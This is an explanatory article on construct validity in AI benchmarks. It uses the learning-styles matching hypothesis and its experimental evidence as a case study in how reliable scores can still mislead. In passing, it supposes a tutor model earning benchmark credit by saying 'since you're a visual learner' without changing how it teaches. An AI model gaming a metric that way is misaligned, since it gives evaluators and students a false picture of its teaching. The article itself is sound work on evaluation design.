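# Construct validity in public-interest AI benchmarks: lessons from learning styles

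## What a benchmark score assumes about the thing it measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's performance on them. Most benchmarks score capability, such as whether the model solves an equation or fixes a bug. Public-interest benchmarks, such as ImpactBench, score whether a model behaves in ways that people think will benefit or harm its users or society. Such a benchmark might raise a model's score for teaching well or supporting a user's autonomy, and lower it for encouraging dependence. Designers can't check a transcript for good teaching or autonomy as directly as they can check for a right answer, so they score behaviours that they take to be signs or causes of these qualities. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty measuring anxiety and intelligence. Psychometrics, the field that studies psychological measurement, uses the term "validity"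 for whether a score means what its users take it to mean.

A metric is one behaviour that a benchmark scores, with the rule for deciding whether it is present and whether it counts for or against the model. A metric for an AI tutor might be "the tutor identifies the student's learning style and presents the material to match it". A learning style is the form of presentation, such as pictures or spoken words, in which a person supposedly learns best. The metric depends on the matching hypothesis, the theory that people learn more when the form of teaching fits their style. Experiments have given that theory little support, although matching sounds like something a good teacher does.

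Suppose a benchmark collects 200 tutoring conversations from each of two models and uses an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's output shows a given behaviour. Model A asks each student how they like to learn and switches to diagrams when the student says "I'm a visual learner". The judge credits it in 190 conversations. Model B gives every student the same worked examples, with a diagram where the topic calls for one, and the judge credits it in 4. A second judge agrees on every conversation. A week later, both groups of students sit the same exam, and their average marks are equal.

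The judges in this example made no mistakes, the ranking is stable, and A matches its teaching to what students report while B does not. But a school that picks A over B because it wants its students to learn more has gained nothing from the benchmark. If A spent five minutes of every lesson on the style interview, its students may even learn slightly less than they would have with B.

### Consistent scores and valid readings

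What went right in the example is reliability, the consistency of a score. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on testing how well people work with AI assistants, give the classical formulation. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

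X = T + E,  ρ = σ²(T) / σ²(X)

If the judge always gives the same conversation the same score, the error variance is zero and the reliability ρ is 1. More conversations can make up for a noisier judge. Lengthening a test by a factor of k with comparable items raises its reliability to kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so a metric with reliability 0.6 on 50 conversations would reach about 0.86 on 200.

The phrase "true score" is easy to misunderstand here. Classical theory defines the true score as the expected value of the observed score, so every test measures its own true score perfectly, as the psychometrician Denny Borsboom points out in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. For model A, T is the average credit that the judge would give it over endless reruns. T does not include what students learn, and improving reliability will not change that. Schimmack argues in *The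 Validation Crisis in Psychology* that without valid measures, we learn nothing even from results that replicate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, applies this point to benchmarks. Larger item pools and tighter confidence intervals improve the estimate of how a model would do on more items of the same kind, but they don't show whether that performance carries over to the property people wanted to know about.

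Such a property is a construct, an attribute that we can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. The hypothetical metric involves two constructs that are easy to confuse. One is the student's learning style, which the tutor has to detect. The other is the tutor's quality as a teacher, which is what the school cares about.

Under the prevailing definition in educational and psychological testing, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of scores, so it is not a property of the test itself. Model A's score of 190 out of 200 could mean that A adjusts its presentation to the style a student reports, and the transcripts are nearly enough to support that interpretation. It could also mean that A responds to what each student needs, that students learn more from A, or that a school should buy A. Each of these interpretations requires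 more evidence than the last, so calling the benchmark "valid" is informative only if the interpretation is specified. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, gives the example of 20 questions on statistical hypothesis testing. If the scores only record achievement in one course, it may be enough to check the questions against the course's objectives, but more ambitious interpretations of the same answers need much stronger evidence.

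### From a network of predictions to a judgment about use

In the first decades of the twentieth century, testers mostly thought of validity as correlation with an outside criterion. That is enough for an employer who wants to predict factory output from a test with wooden blocks and doesn't need to know what the test measures. But anxiety has no agreed criterion, and any proposed criterion would itself need validating. Hathcoat illustrates this circularity with apples. To find out whether colour separates good apples from bad ones, one must already know which apples are good.

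Cronbach and Meehl had both served on an American Psychological Association committee that was working out what testers should investigate before publishing a test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), they proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a network of laws that ties it to other constructs and, at some points, to observable things. To validate an interpretation of a test, one derives predictions from the network and checks whether they hold. This is the basis for their often-quoted remark that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

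Their invented example is a test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which should correlate with ambition. These results fit the anxiety interpretation but not the ambition one. Psychometricians now call the high correlations convergent evidence (agreement with other measures of the same construct) and the low ones discriminant evidence (difference from measures of other constructs).

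A network for learning styles would need predictions of the same kind. If one questionnaire classes a student as visual, another should too, and so should a retest a month later. The student should also learn more when the material suits the label. Tutors that score high on the metric should also have students who learn more, but this prediction fails for models A and B.

Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations when a prediction fails: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study did not test the prediction properly. A researcher may bet on any of them, but a revised theory must be tested on new data, normally before publication. People who only want to use the test may not choose among the explanations, and must treat negative evidence from a proper study as a "stop sign" until someone reconciles the test with the construct or abandons it. A benchmark designer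 who borrows the matching hypothesis from education is in the same position as these users, because the designer relies on the hypothesis without investigating it.

Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, broadened the idea of validity to include what people do with scores. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) restates a 1989 definition of validity as a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. A "score" can be any coding of consistent behaviour, and it can describe groups, institutions or objects as well as people, so the definition also applies to an LLM judge's verdicts on a tutor. Messick distinguishes six aspects of this judgment.

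| Aspect | Evidence required | A question for the learning-style metric |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks are relevant to the construct and represent all its important parts | Do the conversations span subjects, ages and kinds of difficulty? |
| Substantive | The processes that the theory names really operate during the task | Does the tutor work out a style, or repeat a label that the student supplied? |
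| Structural | The scoring rule fits the structure of the construct | Should good matching make up for a wrong explanation? |
| Generalisability | Scores hold across tasks, settings, groups, occasions and raters | Does A still beat B in another subject, or with another judge? |
| External | Scores relate to other measures and to outcomes as the theory predicts | Do students of high-scoring tutors learn more? |
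| Consequential | The intended and unintended effects of using the scores are known and defensible | What happens to students once developers build tutors to score well? |

Two things threaten the judgment. In "construct underrepresentation", the assessment leaves out part of the construct, as a teaching benchmark would if it scored whether explanations matched a student's learning style but not whether they were correct. In "construct-irrelevant variance", something other than the construct raises or lowers the scores. Peh and colleagues describe a new instance of this on a test of how well people use AI, where a candidate can paste the task into the assistant, submit the reply, and earn marks without the skill. Similarly, a tutor could earn marks for matching by saying "since you're a visual learner" without changing how it teaches.

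What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct that the designers have in mind, and Messick admits that this is contentious. Skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a legitimate part of a test of broader mathematical competence. The hypothetical metric may contain no irrelevant variance as a measure of the tendency to match, but if matching does nothing for learning, all of its variance is irrelevant to teaching quality.

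Messick holds that bad consequences count against a score's validity only when they result from one of the two threats. The lost lesson time in model A's classroom is such a consequence. When an accurate test has unwelcome results, what to do about them is a matter of social policy.

### Whether the attribute has to exist

Borsboom thinks this whole development went in the wrong direction. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much shorter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Validity in this sense is a property of the test and has no degrees. Validation is the separate activity of finding out whether a test has that property.

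Borsboom's dissertation argues that correlating with an attribute is not the same as measuring it. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning, but an instrument that measures the thunder does not measure the lightning. Height and weight correlate at about .80, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. Borsboom also argues that networks of expected relations don't help much in psychology because they are too loose. If "intelligence" is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, many different things would fit the definition.

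The two camps disagree most clearly when the evidence is good but the attribute does not exist. The article *Truth and evidence in validity theory* uses the example of phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning bodies gave off. The chemists had strong evidence for their interpretations of phlogiston measurements. If validity is only a matter of how well evidence supports an interpretation, those interpretations were valid at the time, even though there was no phlogiston to measure. Messick accepted something similar. In a 1998 paper that Hathcoat quotes, he allowed for "useful constructs having no counterpart in reality". Borsboom says he does not understand how the question of validity could even arise for such constructs.

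In practice the two positions differ less than their rhetoric suggests, because the only way to establish that an attribute exists is to gather evidence. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter therefore uses Borsboom's two conditions to define validity and Messick's accumulation of evidence to assess it. But the phlogiston case should worry benchmark designers. Testers have traditionally relied on experts to judge whether a test's content is relevant. A panel of teachers who all believed in matching would readily approve the hypothetical metric, and their agreement would be evidence of a sort, but it would not make the metric any better.

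Under Borsboom's definition, the tutor's style interview cannot measure the form of presentation in which a student learns best if nothing about the student determines that form. This is true even if the interview gives tidy results, though it may well measure a preference. The metric is still a valid measure of the tutor's tendency to match its presentation to the student's style, because that tendency exists and causes the judge's verdicts. Whether the tendency helps anyone is a question of validity under Messick's definition but not under Borsboom's. A public-interest benchmark has to address that question, whether or not it is called validity.

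Borsboom distinguishes measuring from indexing, which complicates the interpretation of benchmarks that add many metrics into one total. Socioeconomic status is an index computed from salary, neighbourhood and education. These components make up the status, and choosing them is a matter of convention and usefulness. A total for "benefit to users", summed over twenty behaviours, looks much more like socioeconomic status than like temperature, which is measured. We can still check whether the judge detects each behaviour, but for the total it makes more sense to ask whether the behaviours included are good for people.

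### Four claims behind a public-interest score

Anyone who uses a public-interest score as a guide to what benefits people makes four assumptions. These draw on the theorists above, though none of them divides the matter in quite this way.

1. The construct is real and measurable. This calls for convergent and discriminant evidence, for stability where the theory predicts stability, and ideally for an intervention that changes the attribute and moves the score with it.
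2. The behaviour helps people. Here the need is for outcome evidence, which psychometrics calls criterion evidence: evidence that the behaviour predicts or causes the benefit. The best kind is an experiment in which some people receive the behaviour and others do not, and the researchers then measure the benefit itself.
3. The score captures the behaviour. One compares the judge with careful human raters, repeats the scoring, and tries to fool the judge with cheap imitations. Reliability belongs under this claim and covers only part of it, since a judge can be wrong in the same way every time.
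4. Acting on the score produces more of the benefit. People choose models by their scores and train models to raise them, so someone has to measure the outcome again afterwards. Cronbach and Meehl cite an older version of this check, from studies of coaching. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their test scores, the test keeps its validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. If only the scores improve, its validity is poor.

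The claims can fail separately. In the story of models A and B, the score measures the behaviour perfectly, but the behaviour does not help. Conversely, prompting students to explain a step in their own words might help them a good deal, while the judge fails to tell a probing prompt from a perfunctory one. A behaviour that helps when a tutor uses it at the right moment could also become a nuisance once training has taught the tutor to use it in every reply. In that case, only the claim about acting on the score is false.

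### A bad measure and a mistaken construct

A score can mislead because of a problem with the measure or with the construct, and the two problems need very different fixes. Stone (2022), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, attributes much of the confusion in the field to a failure to distinguish them, and uses "construct validity" for a feature of measures and "construct legitimacy" for a feature of the construct itself. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes a similar distinction between validating tests and evaluating scientific theories.

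The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes a coding benchmark that gives very stable rankings but whose scores reflect memorization of particular solutions rather than coding ability. Its designers took the items from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones whose training data included that site. New items would fix this benchmark because coding ability is real. They would not fix the learning-style metric, which produces a ranking that has no bearing on learning. A more accurate judge, a longer test and a finer rubric would make that ranking more precise, and would probably make people trust it more.

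One failed prediction cannot show which fault is present, as Cronbach and Meehl noted, but a pattern of failures can. If a prediction holds with most measures of a construct but fails with one, that measure is suspect. If it fails with every well-made measure tried, the theory is suspect. The data that benchmarks normally produce give limited help with this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for developers to publish a model's response to every item, and supports the call with an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. Such records can expose faulty questions and items that do not belong together. They would not have revealed a problem with model A, because the responses come from models and the missing fact concerns students.

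A defender of the metric could still argue that a learning style was only ever a preference, but the metric would then reward tutors for accommodating that preference. Some students do prefer diagrams, and a tutor might reasonably oblige them. For Cronbach and Meehl, however, changing the network around a construct redefines the construct, and the new interpretation needs new data. A designer who still wanted to give credit for learning would have to start collecting evidence again.

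## What the learning-styles hypothesis claims and what would prove it

A teacher can find out whether a student likes diagrams by asking. The learning-styles hypothesis is about whether the student learns more from them, which is harder to find out. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008), a review of the evidence by four cognitive psychologists, uses the term for the idea that people differ in which mode of instruction or study is most effective for them. A style in this sense is a lasting characteristic of the person.

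Suppose Maya has to learn how blood flows through the heart. To have a visual learning style, she would have to learn more from a labelled diagram than from a page of text because of the kind of learner she is, while a classmate of a different kind learned more from the text. Her preferences, abilities, prior knowledge and learning strategies don't give her a visual learning style. If she picks the diagram when her teacher offers both, she has a preference. If she is unusually good at rotating shapes in her head, she has an ability that will help her with some topics however anyone teaches them. If she already knows how a valve works, she has prior knowledge and can skip an explanation that a classmate needs. If she covers the diagram and redraws it from memory, she is using a learning strategy, which she learned from a friend and could teach to anyone else.

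Pashler and colleagues suspect that the general public hardly distinguishes styles from abilities. The two are easy to confuse because it seems sensible to use pictures to teach someone who is good with pictures. But in a 2006 study by Massa and Mayer that the review describes, students' preferences for pictures or words had hardly any relationship to their measured abilities. Differences in ability appear when one group does better on a spatial test and another does better on a verbal test, a pattern the psychologist Louis Thurstone was documenting in the 1930s. This pattern doesn't show that two people need different lessons to do well at the same thing.

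### Four schemes and what their questionnaires ask

In a 2004 review for a British research centre, *Learning styles and pedagogy in post-16 learning*, Coffield, Moseley and colleagues counted 71 models of learning styles. Many were minor adaptations of a few leading models, but the leading models define a style in different ways.

VARK sorts people by the form in which they like to receive information: visual, auditory, read/write or kinesthetic (learning by doing). The University of Michigan's *Roundup on Research* (2024), a guide for teaching staff, calls it the most popular scheme and the least validated. VARK-Learn's *The VARK Questionnaire* (2019) has 16 situations with four answers each, and respondents may circle as many answers as they like. In one situation, the respondent imagines having a heart problem and chooses between something to read, a plastic model, a spoken description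 and a diagram. Choosing the model adds a point for kinesthetic. Two items come closer to the hypothesis by asking what the respondent would learn most or best from, but the answer is still a guess, because the questionnaire doesn't require respondents to learn anything.

Richard Felder, a chemical engineer, and Linda Silverman, an educational psychologist, designed their scheme in the late 1980s with engineering students in mind. It has four scales: sensing (facts and procedures) or intuitive (theories and meanings), visual or verbal, active or reflective, and sequential (small steps) or global (large leaps). Its questionnaire, the Index of Learning Styles, has 11 two-choice questions for each scale. In *Richard Felder's Responses to Frequently Asked Questions about the ILS*, Felder gives the example of whether a student usually works through maths problems one step at a time or often just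 sees the solution and then struggles to find the steps. In *Index of Learning Styles Questionnaire*, Felder and Soloman tell students who find both answers true to choose the one that applies more often across all their courses. A student who wants diagrams in chemistry and prose in history therefore gets a single visual-verbal score for both subjects.

The two schemes can classify the same students differently. Someone who loves books and someone who loves podcasts have different styles under VARK, but both are verbal learners under Felder and Silverman's scheme. Felder defends grouping them by arguing that the brain generally converts written words into their spoken equivalents. A tutor trying to match its teaching to these two students would have to choose between the schemes.

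David Kolb, a professor of organisational behaviour, sorts people by how they deal with experience. His Learning Style Inventory has 12 incomplete sentences, and respondents rank four endings for each. The endings for "I learn best from" are personal relationships, observation, rational theories, and a chance to try out and practise. The rankings place respondents on two scales, one running from concrete experience to abstract thinking and the other from reflection to experiment. The four combinations are Kolb's learning styles. An abstract and active person has a "converging" style and is supposedly good at solving practical problems. The ranks for each sentence add up to 10, so nobody can score high on everything. Coffield and colleagues report that some critics think this hides how the four modes of learning, the ends of the two scales, relate to each other.

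Richard Riding's Cognitive Styles Analysis uses a computer to time people on simple tasks instead of asking them to describe themselves. It places someone between "verbaliser" and "imager" by comparing how fast they judge whether things belong to the same category with how fast they judge whether things have the same colour. A second pair of tasks, matching whole figures and finding a shape hidden inside a figure, places them between "holist" and "analytic". Riding regards these styles as fixed, unlike strategies, which people can learn and change.

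The people who devised these schemes don't all recommend matching. Riding does, at least for less able learners, but Kolb wants students to become competent in all four modes. Felder and Spurlin (2005), in *Applications, Reliability and Validity of the Index of Learning Styles*, write that the point of identifying styles is "not to label individual students and modify instruction to fit their labels". They think a serious mismatch can leave students bored and discouraged, and they cite studies in which matching seemed to help. But they argue that engineers will need the skills on both sides of each scale, so a good course should sometimes suit a student's preference and sometimes go against it.

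### Whether the inventories measure anything stable

A tutor can't match its teaching to a style unless someone can measure the style. Coffield and colleagues chose 13 influential models and looked for independent evidence on four points: whether an inventory's items agree with one another (internal consistency), whether people get similar scores when they retake it (test-retest reliability), whether it measures the construct it names (construct validity), and whether its scores predict performance (predictive validity). The reviewers regarded these as minimum standards for any instrument used to redesign teaching.

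Only the Cognitive Style Index met all four criteria. Allinson and Hayes designed it for businesses and other organisations, and its items are about how people make decisions at work, so even this success gives little support to the idea of visual and verbal learners. Two other models met three criteria, and three met two. Four met only one, including Kolb's and the Dunn and Dunn model, which many American elementary schools were using. Riding's and one other met none, and the last was too new to judge.

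Riding had published no reliability figures for his test, but other researchers had. When 50 undergraduates took it twice, their two scores on the verbaliser-imager scale correlated at only 0.27. If that correlation is a fair estimate of reliability, little more than a quarter of the variance in scores came from anything stable about the students. In another study, 38 students retook the test after 12 days and the correlation was −0.21. The correlations for the holist-analytic scale were higher, at 0.53 and 0.56. Riding replied that a test can be valid without being reliable, because people show their natural style when they first take it. Coffield and colleagues point out that people may well be less relaxed the first time, when they don't know how hard the tasks will be.

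Kolb's inventory met only one criterion, test-retest reliability, and even that was long disputed. In one study of an earlier version, 56% of respondents kept the same style on a second test and 16% switched to the opposite one. Reliability rose sharply when researchers shuffled the order of the answers.

The 13 models did not include VARK or Felder and Silverman's scheme. Felder and Spurlin defend the Index of Learning Styles by citing three studies in which retest scores correlated well enough over four weeks to eight months. They accept an internal-consistency coefficient of 0.5, rather than the 0.75 they would expect from an achievement test, because preferences depend on the situation. That is a fair description of preferences, but it makes the score less useful for deciding how to present the next lesson.

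### What the matching hypothesis predicts

Even a perfectly reliable questionnaire would leave the matching hypothesis untested. The hypothesis is that each group learns more from teaching that fits its own style than from teaching that fits another group's style. For visual and verbal learners who take the same test, it makes two predictions:

1. Visual learners score higher on average after studying diagrams than after studying text.
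2. Verbal learners score higher on average after studying text than after studying diagrams.

The meshing hypothesis, as Pashler and colleagues call it, is that people learn best when teaching matches their learning style. For it to hold, visual learners have to do best with diagrams and verbal learners have to do best with text. Pashler and colleagues treat it as one version of a broader hypothesis, that the best method depends in some way on the learner's style. If visual learners did best with text and verbal learners with diagrams, the broader hypothesis would be right and the meshing hypothesis would be wrong.

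Much of the evidence offered for matching doesn't test either prediction. Students may say they enjoyed lessons in their own style, but the University of Michigan guide points out that satisfaction is not learning. Students are also poor judges of how much they have learned. In many experiments that Pashler and colleagues mention, people who received the less effective instruction predicted better results for themselves than people who received the more effective instruction. For example, performance improves quickly during practice when similar problems are grouped together, while mixing and spacing them feels slower but often produces longer-lasting learning. This is also a problem for the questionnaires, which mostly record what people believe about their own learning.

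Correlations between style and grades don't test the hypothesis either. Psychologists call people "field independent" if they easily pick out a detail from its surroundings, and some treat this as a style. Coffield and colleagues reproduce a tally of 32 results on field independence and attainment among older students. Field-independent students did better in 28 of them, and the other four showed no significant difference. This suggests that field independence is partly an ability. The tally doesn't show whether the other students would learn more from a different kind of lesson, because it compares students rather than lessons.

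A teacher might also add diagrams, discussion and practical work for the whole class and find that marks go up. This would be a good reason to vary teaching, but it would not test whether particular students need particular forms of instruction, because every student received all of them.

### The experiment that would test it

Pashler and colleagues set out four requirements for a study that could support the hypothesis. Researchers must first divide learners into at least two groups by some measure of learning style. Within each group, they must randomly assign learners to one of at least two teaching methods. If students or teachers chose the method, the visual learners who studied diagrams might already differ from the visual learners who studied text. Everyone must then take the same test, since otherwise a difference in marks could come from the tests. Finally, the results must show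 a crossover interaction, in which the method with the best average result in one group differs from the method with the best average result in another.

An example with invented scores shows why the fourth requirement is necessary. Half of a school's students are visual learners and half are verbal learners. The school assigns half of each group to diagrams and the other half to text. The table gives two possible sets of results, with the average mark the school could expect from each way of teaching.

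| | Without a crossover | With a crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Visual learners, diagrams | 78 | 78 |
| Visual learners, text | 70 | 70 |
| Verbal learners, diagrams | 74 | 69 |
| Verbal learners, text | 69 | 74 |
| School average, matched teaching | 73.5 | 76 |
| School average, mismatched teaching | 72 | 69.5 |
| School average, diagrams for everyone | 76 | 73.5 |
| School average, text for everyone | 69.5 | 72 |

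Without a crossover, matched students beat mismatched students by 1.5 marks. A researcher who made only this comparison could report that matching works. But the verbal learners scored 5 marks higher with diagrams than with the format that matched their style, so the school would do best to give everyone diagrams. Its average would then be 76, compared with 73.5 under matching.

With a crossover, the visual learners' results are the same, but the verbal learners now do 5 marks better with text. Matching the format to the learner produces an average of 76, compared with 73.5 for the best single format. Knowing who is a visual learner helps only in this case.

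The arithmetic is general. Let a be the number of marks that visual learners gain from diagrams compared with text, and let b be the same gain for verbal learners. With groups of equal size,

matched − mismatched = (a − b) / 2

matched − diagrams for everyone = −b / 2

Without the crossover, visual learners gain 8 from diagrams (a) and verbal learners gain 5 (b), so matched students average 1.5 more than mismatched ones, but 2.5 less than if everyone got diagrams. Matched students will beat mismatched ones whenever visual learners gain more from diagrams than verbal learners do. But matching beats giving everyone diagrams only if b is negative, meaning that diagrams make verbal learners do worse. A meta-analysis that averages the gap between matched and mismatched students can therefore find a positive effect even where one format is best for everyone.

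Graphs can also mislead here. Suppose one group scores 80 with the first method and 20 with the second, while the other group scores 60 and 40. If a researcher puts the method on the horizontal axis and draws a line for each group, the lines cross even though both groups do better with the first method. Pashler and colleagues therefore require the lines to cross when learning style is on the horizontal axis. The groups don't have to be equally good students. Every visual learner could outscore every verbal learner, and the lines would still cross if the two groups had different best methods.

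### Whether a crossover is too much to ask

An interaction can be real without being a crossover. In the first column of the table, visual learners gain 8 marks from diagrams and verbal learners gain 5, and a psychologist might reasonably take that as evidence that style has something to do with learning. One reviewer of the article by Pashler and colleagues suggested that if a method helps one group and makes no difference to another, it could be worth finding out who belongs to which group. The authors agreed that this might be true under some assumptions, but said they had found no such results in the learning-styles literature.

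Whether an interaction without a crossover would justify matching depends on what the method costs. If verbal learners do equally well with diagrams and text, b is zero and giving everyone diagrams produces as much learning as matching. Matching would then save the school only the cost of providing diagrams to students who don't benefit from them, and the school would have to pay for sorting the students. If verbal learners do even slightly better with diagrams, matching lowers their marks. A smaller interaction may therefore interest a theorist of learning, but teaching the groups differently produces more learning than the best single method only if there is a crossover.

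Smaller interactions are also more likely to depend on the marking scale, because marks have no natural unit. If the examiners counted each mark above 74 as a quarter of a mark, the visual learners' gain in the first column would shrink from 8 to 5 and the interaction would disappear. The crossover in the second column would remain under any rescaling that kept the four averages in the same order.

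Even a crossover might not justify matching in practice. Schools would have to test students, train teachers and prepare separate materials, so Pashler and colleagues want the effect to be large and robust as well as statistically significant. Software that can produce a diagram or a page of text on request makes some of this cheaper, but the benefits of matching must still outweigh its costs. If verbal learners would learn more from diagrams, a tutor that gives them text serves them poorly even if the text costs nothing to produce.

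A defender of learning styles could instead blame the questionnaires. Suppose the crossover in the second column is real, but 40% of the students in each group have the wrong label. Students labelled "visual" would then gain an average of 2.8 marks from diagrams, and those labelled "verbal" would gain 0.2, so the results would show no crossover. Poor measurement may therefore explain why an experiment finds no crossover, and it is one of the explanations Cronbach and Meehl allow for a failed prediction. But a school or tutor that wanted to match teaching to learning styles would have to use the same labels, and with labels this poor, students would learn slightly more if everyone got diagrams.

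## What experiments and meta-analyses of matching found

In their 2008 review, Pashler and colleagues found very few experiments that could have shown a crossover, and no adequate evidence that matching works. Researchers have since run the kind of experiment the review called for, and most have found no crossover. But the studies are small, and meta-analyses of them have produced estimates ranging from no benefit to a very large one.

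### Experiments that found no crossover

Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal, in *Matching Learning Style to Instructional Method* (2015), gave a learning-styles inventory to 121 adults aged 25 to 40, all with bachelor's degrees. They could class 37 as auditory learners and 31 as "visual word" learners, who prefer to read. The other 53 fell clearly into neither group. The researchers then randomly assigned about half of the participants either to listen to an audiobook or to read an e-text of the same 3,184 words from *Unbroken*, a non-fiction book about the Second World War. (The rest went into a separate study.) Everyone took the same 48-question test immediately afterwards and again two weeks later. For the 41 people with a clear style, the average scores were:

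| | Immediate test | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Auditory learners, audiobook | 29.8 | 26.6 |
| Auditory learners, text | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| Visual word learners, audiobook | 34.6 | 32.7 |
| Visual word learners, text | 34.2 | 31.8 |

Both groups did slightly better with the format that did not match their style, but chance could easily produce differences this small. On the first test, scores averaged 1 mark lower with matching. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well), calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 4 marks lower to 2 marks higher. Two marks is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, so this experiment alone can't rule out a modest benefit.

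All 121 participants also took separate tests of listening and reading comprehension. People with a stronger auditory preference tended to score lower on the listening test (a correlation of −0.31), and visual word learners scored higher than auditory learners on both tests. A high auditory score on the inventory doesn't identify people who are good at learning by ear.

The same team repeated the comparison with fifth graders at a rural Pennsylvania school in *Providing Instruction Based on Students’ Learning Style Preferences Does Not Improve Learning* (Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal, 2020). Each child read one set of 13 short passages and listened to another, answering written questions after each passage. Of the 107 children in the main analysis, only 34 had a clear style, 12 auditory and 22 visual. Both groups did a little better when listening, and there was no significant interaction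 between style and format. Across the two formats, the visual learners averaged 39.1 marks and the auditory learners 28.6. According to the inventory, auditory learners should tell their teachers that they need to hear difficult material before reading about it. Children who already struggle with reading could get less practice at it if they follow that advice.

Other experiments have compared pictures with words. Mayer and Massa, in *Three Facets of Visual and Verbal Learners* (2003), gave 95 college students 14 measures related to visual and verbal thinking. Questionnaires about style, preferences between formats, and tests of spatial ability fell into separate clusters, so the same student could be a "visual learner" on one kind of measure and not on another. In 2006 Massa and Mayer tested whether lessons should be designed differently to suit such differences. College students, and then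 adults outside college, took a computer lesson on electronics with help screens containing either text or illustrations. Neither experiment found a significant interaction between the learner's style and the type of help screen.

In a 2018 experiment by Cuevas and Dawson, picturing statements worked much better than attending to their sound for both visual and auditory learners. The researchers used the VARK questionnaire to classify 183 students as visual or auditory and gave them 20 statements to remember. They told some students to picture each statement and others to consider how its words were pronounced. Students who pictured the statements scored higher by about 2.1 standard deviations among visual learners and about 2.9 among auditory learners. A study of visual learners alone would have seemed to support matching. The Learning Scientists' *Pitting Learning Styles Against Dual Coding*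 points out that auditory learners scored slightly higher than visual learners in the picturing condition, though the difference was probably due to chance.

### An experiment that seemed to support matching

Lehmann and Seufert (2020), in *The Interaction Between Text Modality and the Learner's Modality Preference Influences Comprehension*, reported partial support for matching. They asked 223 students at a German university whether they preferred listening or reading, and invited the third with the strongest preference for each. The researchers randomly assigned the 42 who took part to read or hear a 661-word scientific text about volcanoes, then tested their recall of facts and their comprehension. The table gives the average percentage of available points.

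| | Recall | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Auditory or mixed preference, heard the text | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| Auditory or mixed preference, read the text | 56.9 | 45.8 |
| Visual preference, heard the text | 47.0 | 39.4 |
| Visual preference, read the text | 62.5 | 66.7 |

The average comprehension scores form a crossover, and the interaction is statistically significant (p = 0.044). But only the visual learners' gain from reading was clearly larger than expected by chance. In the other group, listeners scored 8.7 percentage points higher than readers, which is about half a point on a comprehension test with only three usable questions worth six points in total. It is also doubtful whether this group had an auditory preference at all. Its members averaged 2.34 on a scale from 1 (auditory) to 4 (visual), just below the midpoint, so Lehmann and Seufert call them "auditive-ambiguous".

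If these averages held in a school with equal numbers in each group, matching would produce an average comprehension score of 60.6%, compared with 56.3% if everyone read the text. Average recall would be slightly higher if everyone read, at 59.7% compared with 58.5% under matching. Lehmann and Seufert had predicted that matching would help on both tests, but they found a significant interaction only for comprehension. That result would not meet the threshold of p < 0.025 set by a common correction for multiple comparisons.

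They suggest that the pattern arises because daily life and school force everyone to practise reading, including people who would rather listen, while people who prefer to read get little practice at learning by ear. That is plausible, but it describes a difference in skill. A student who learns poorly from lectures for lack of practice might benefit more from practice than from a tutor that always supplies text.

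### What the syntheses reported

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. To put different tests on a common scale, researchers usually divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation of the scores. The result is an effect size, written d or g (the two differ slightly in small samples). With an effect of 0.31 and normally distributed scores, the average matched student would outscore about 62% of mismatched students.

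Several teams have applied this method to learning styles, using different rules for which studies to include. Peterson and Meissel (2015) pooled 15 studies that used Riding's Cognitive Styles Analysis. Aslaksen and Lorås (2018), in *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, looked for experiments that met the criteria of Pashler and colleagues and found ten papers, though they thought only the 2015 audiobook experiment fully met them. Erdem and Kaf (2023), in *Effect of learning styles on academic achievement*, pooled 18 experiments on instruction based on learning styles.

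In 2024 Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger pooled 21 studies that compared learning from material that did or did not match students' learning styles. Clinton-Lisell describes the work for general readers in KSTP's *Here's what happens when teachers tailor their lessons*. John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary reviewed 17 meta-analyses, with about 105,000 participants according to the Association for Business Psychology's *From Categories to Clarity*. Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025) gives their averages separately for tests of matching and for studies that only correlate style with achievement.

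| Synthesis | Evidence pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peterson and Meissel | 15 studies using Riding's test | No reliable evidence that matching raised achievement |
| Aslaksen and Lorås | 22 effect sizes from 11 experiments | g = −0.09 for visual matching (95% CI −0.74 to 0.58); g = −0.27 for auditory matching (−0.87 to 0.32) |
| Erdem and Kaf | 18 experiments on style-based instruction | Effect size 0.93 |
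| Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger | 21 studies, 101 effect sizes, 1,712 participants | g = 0.31 (95% CI 0.05 to 0.57); crossover on 26% of outcome measures |
| Hattie and O'Leary, tests of matching | Meta-analyses of matching | d = 0.04 |
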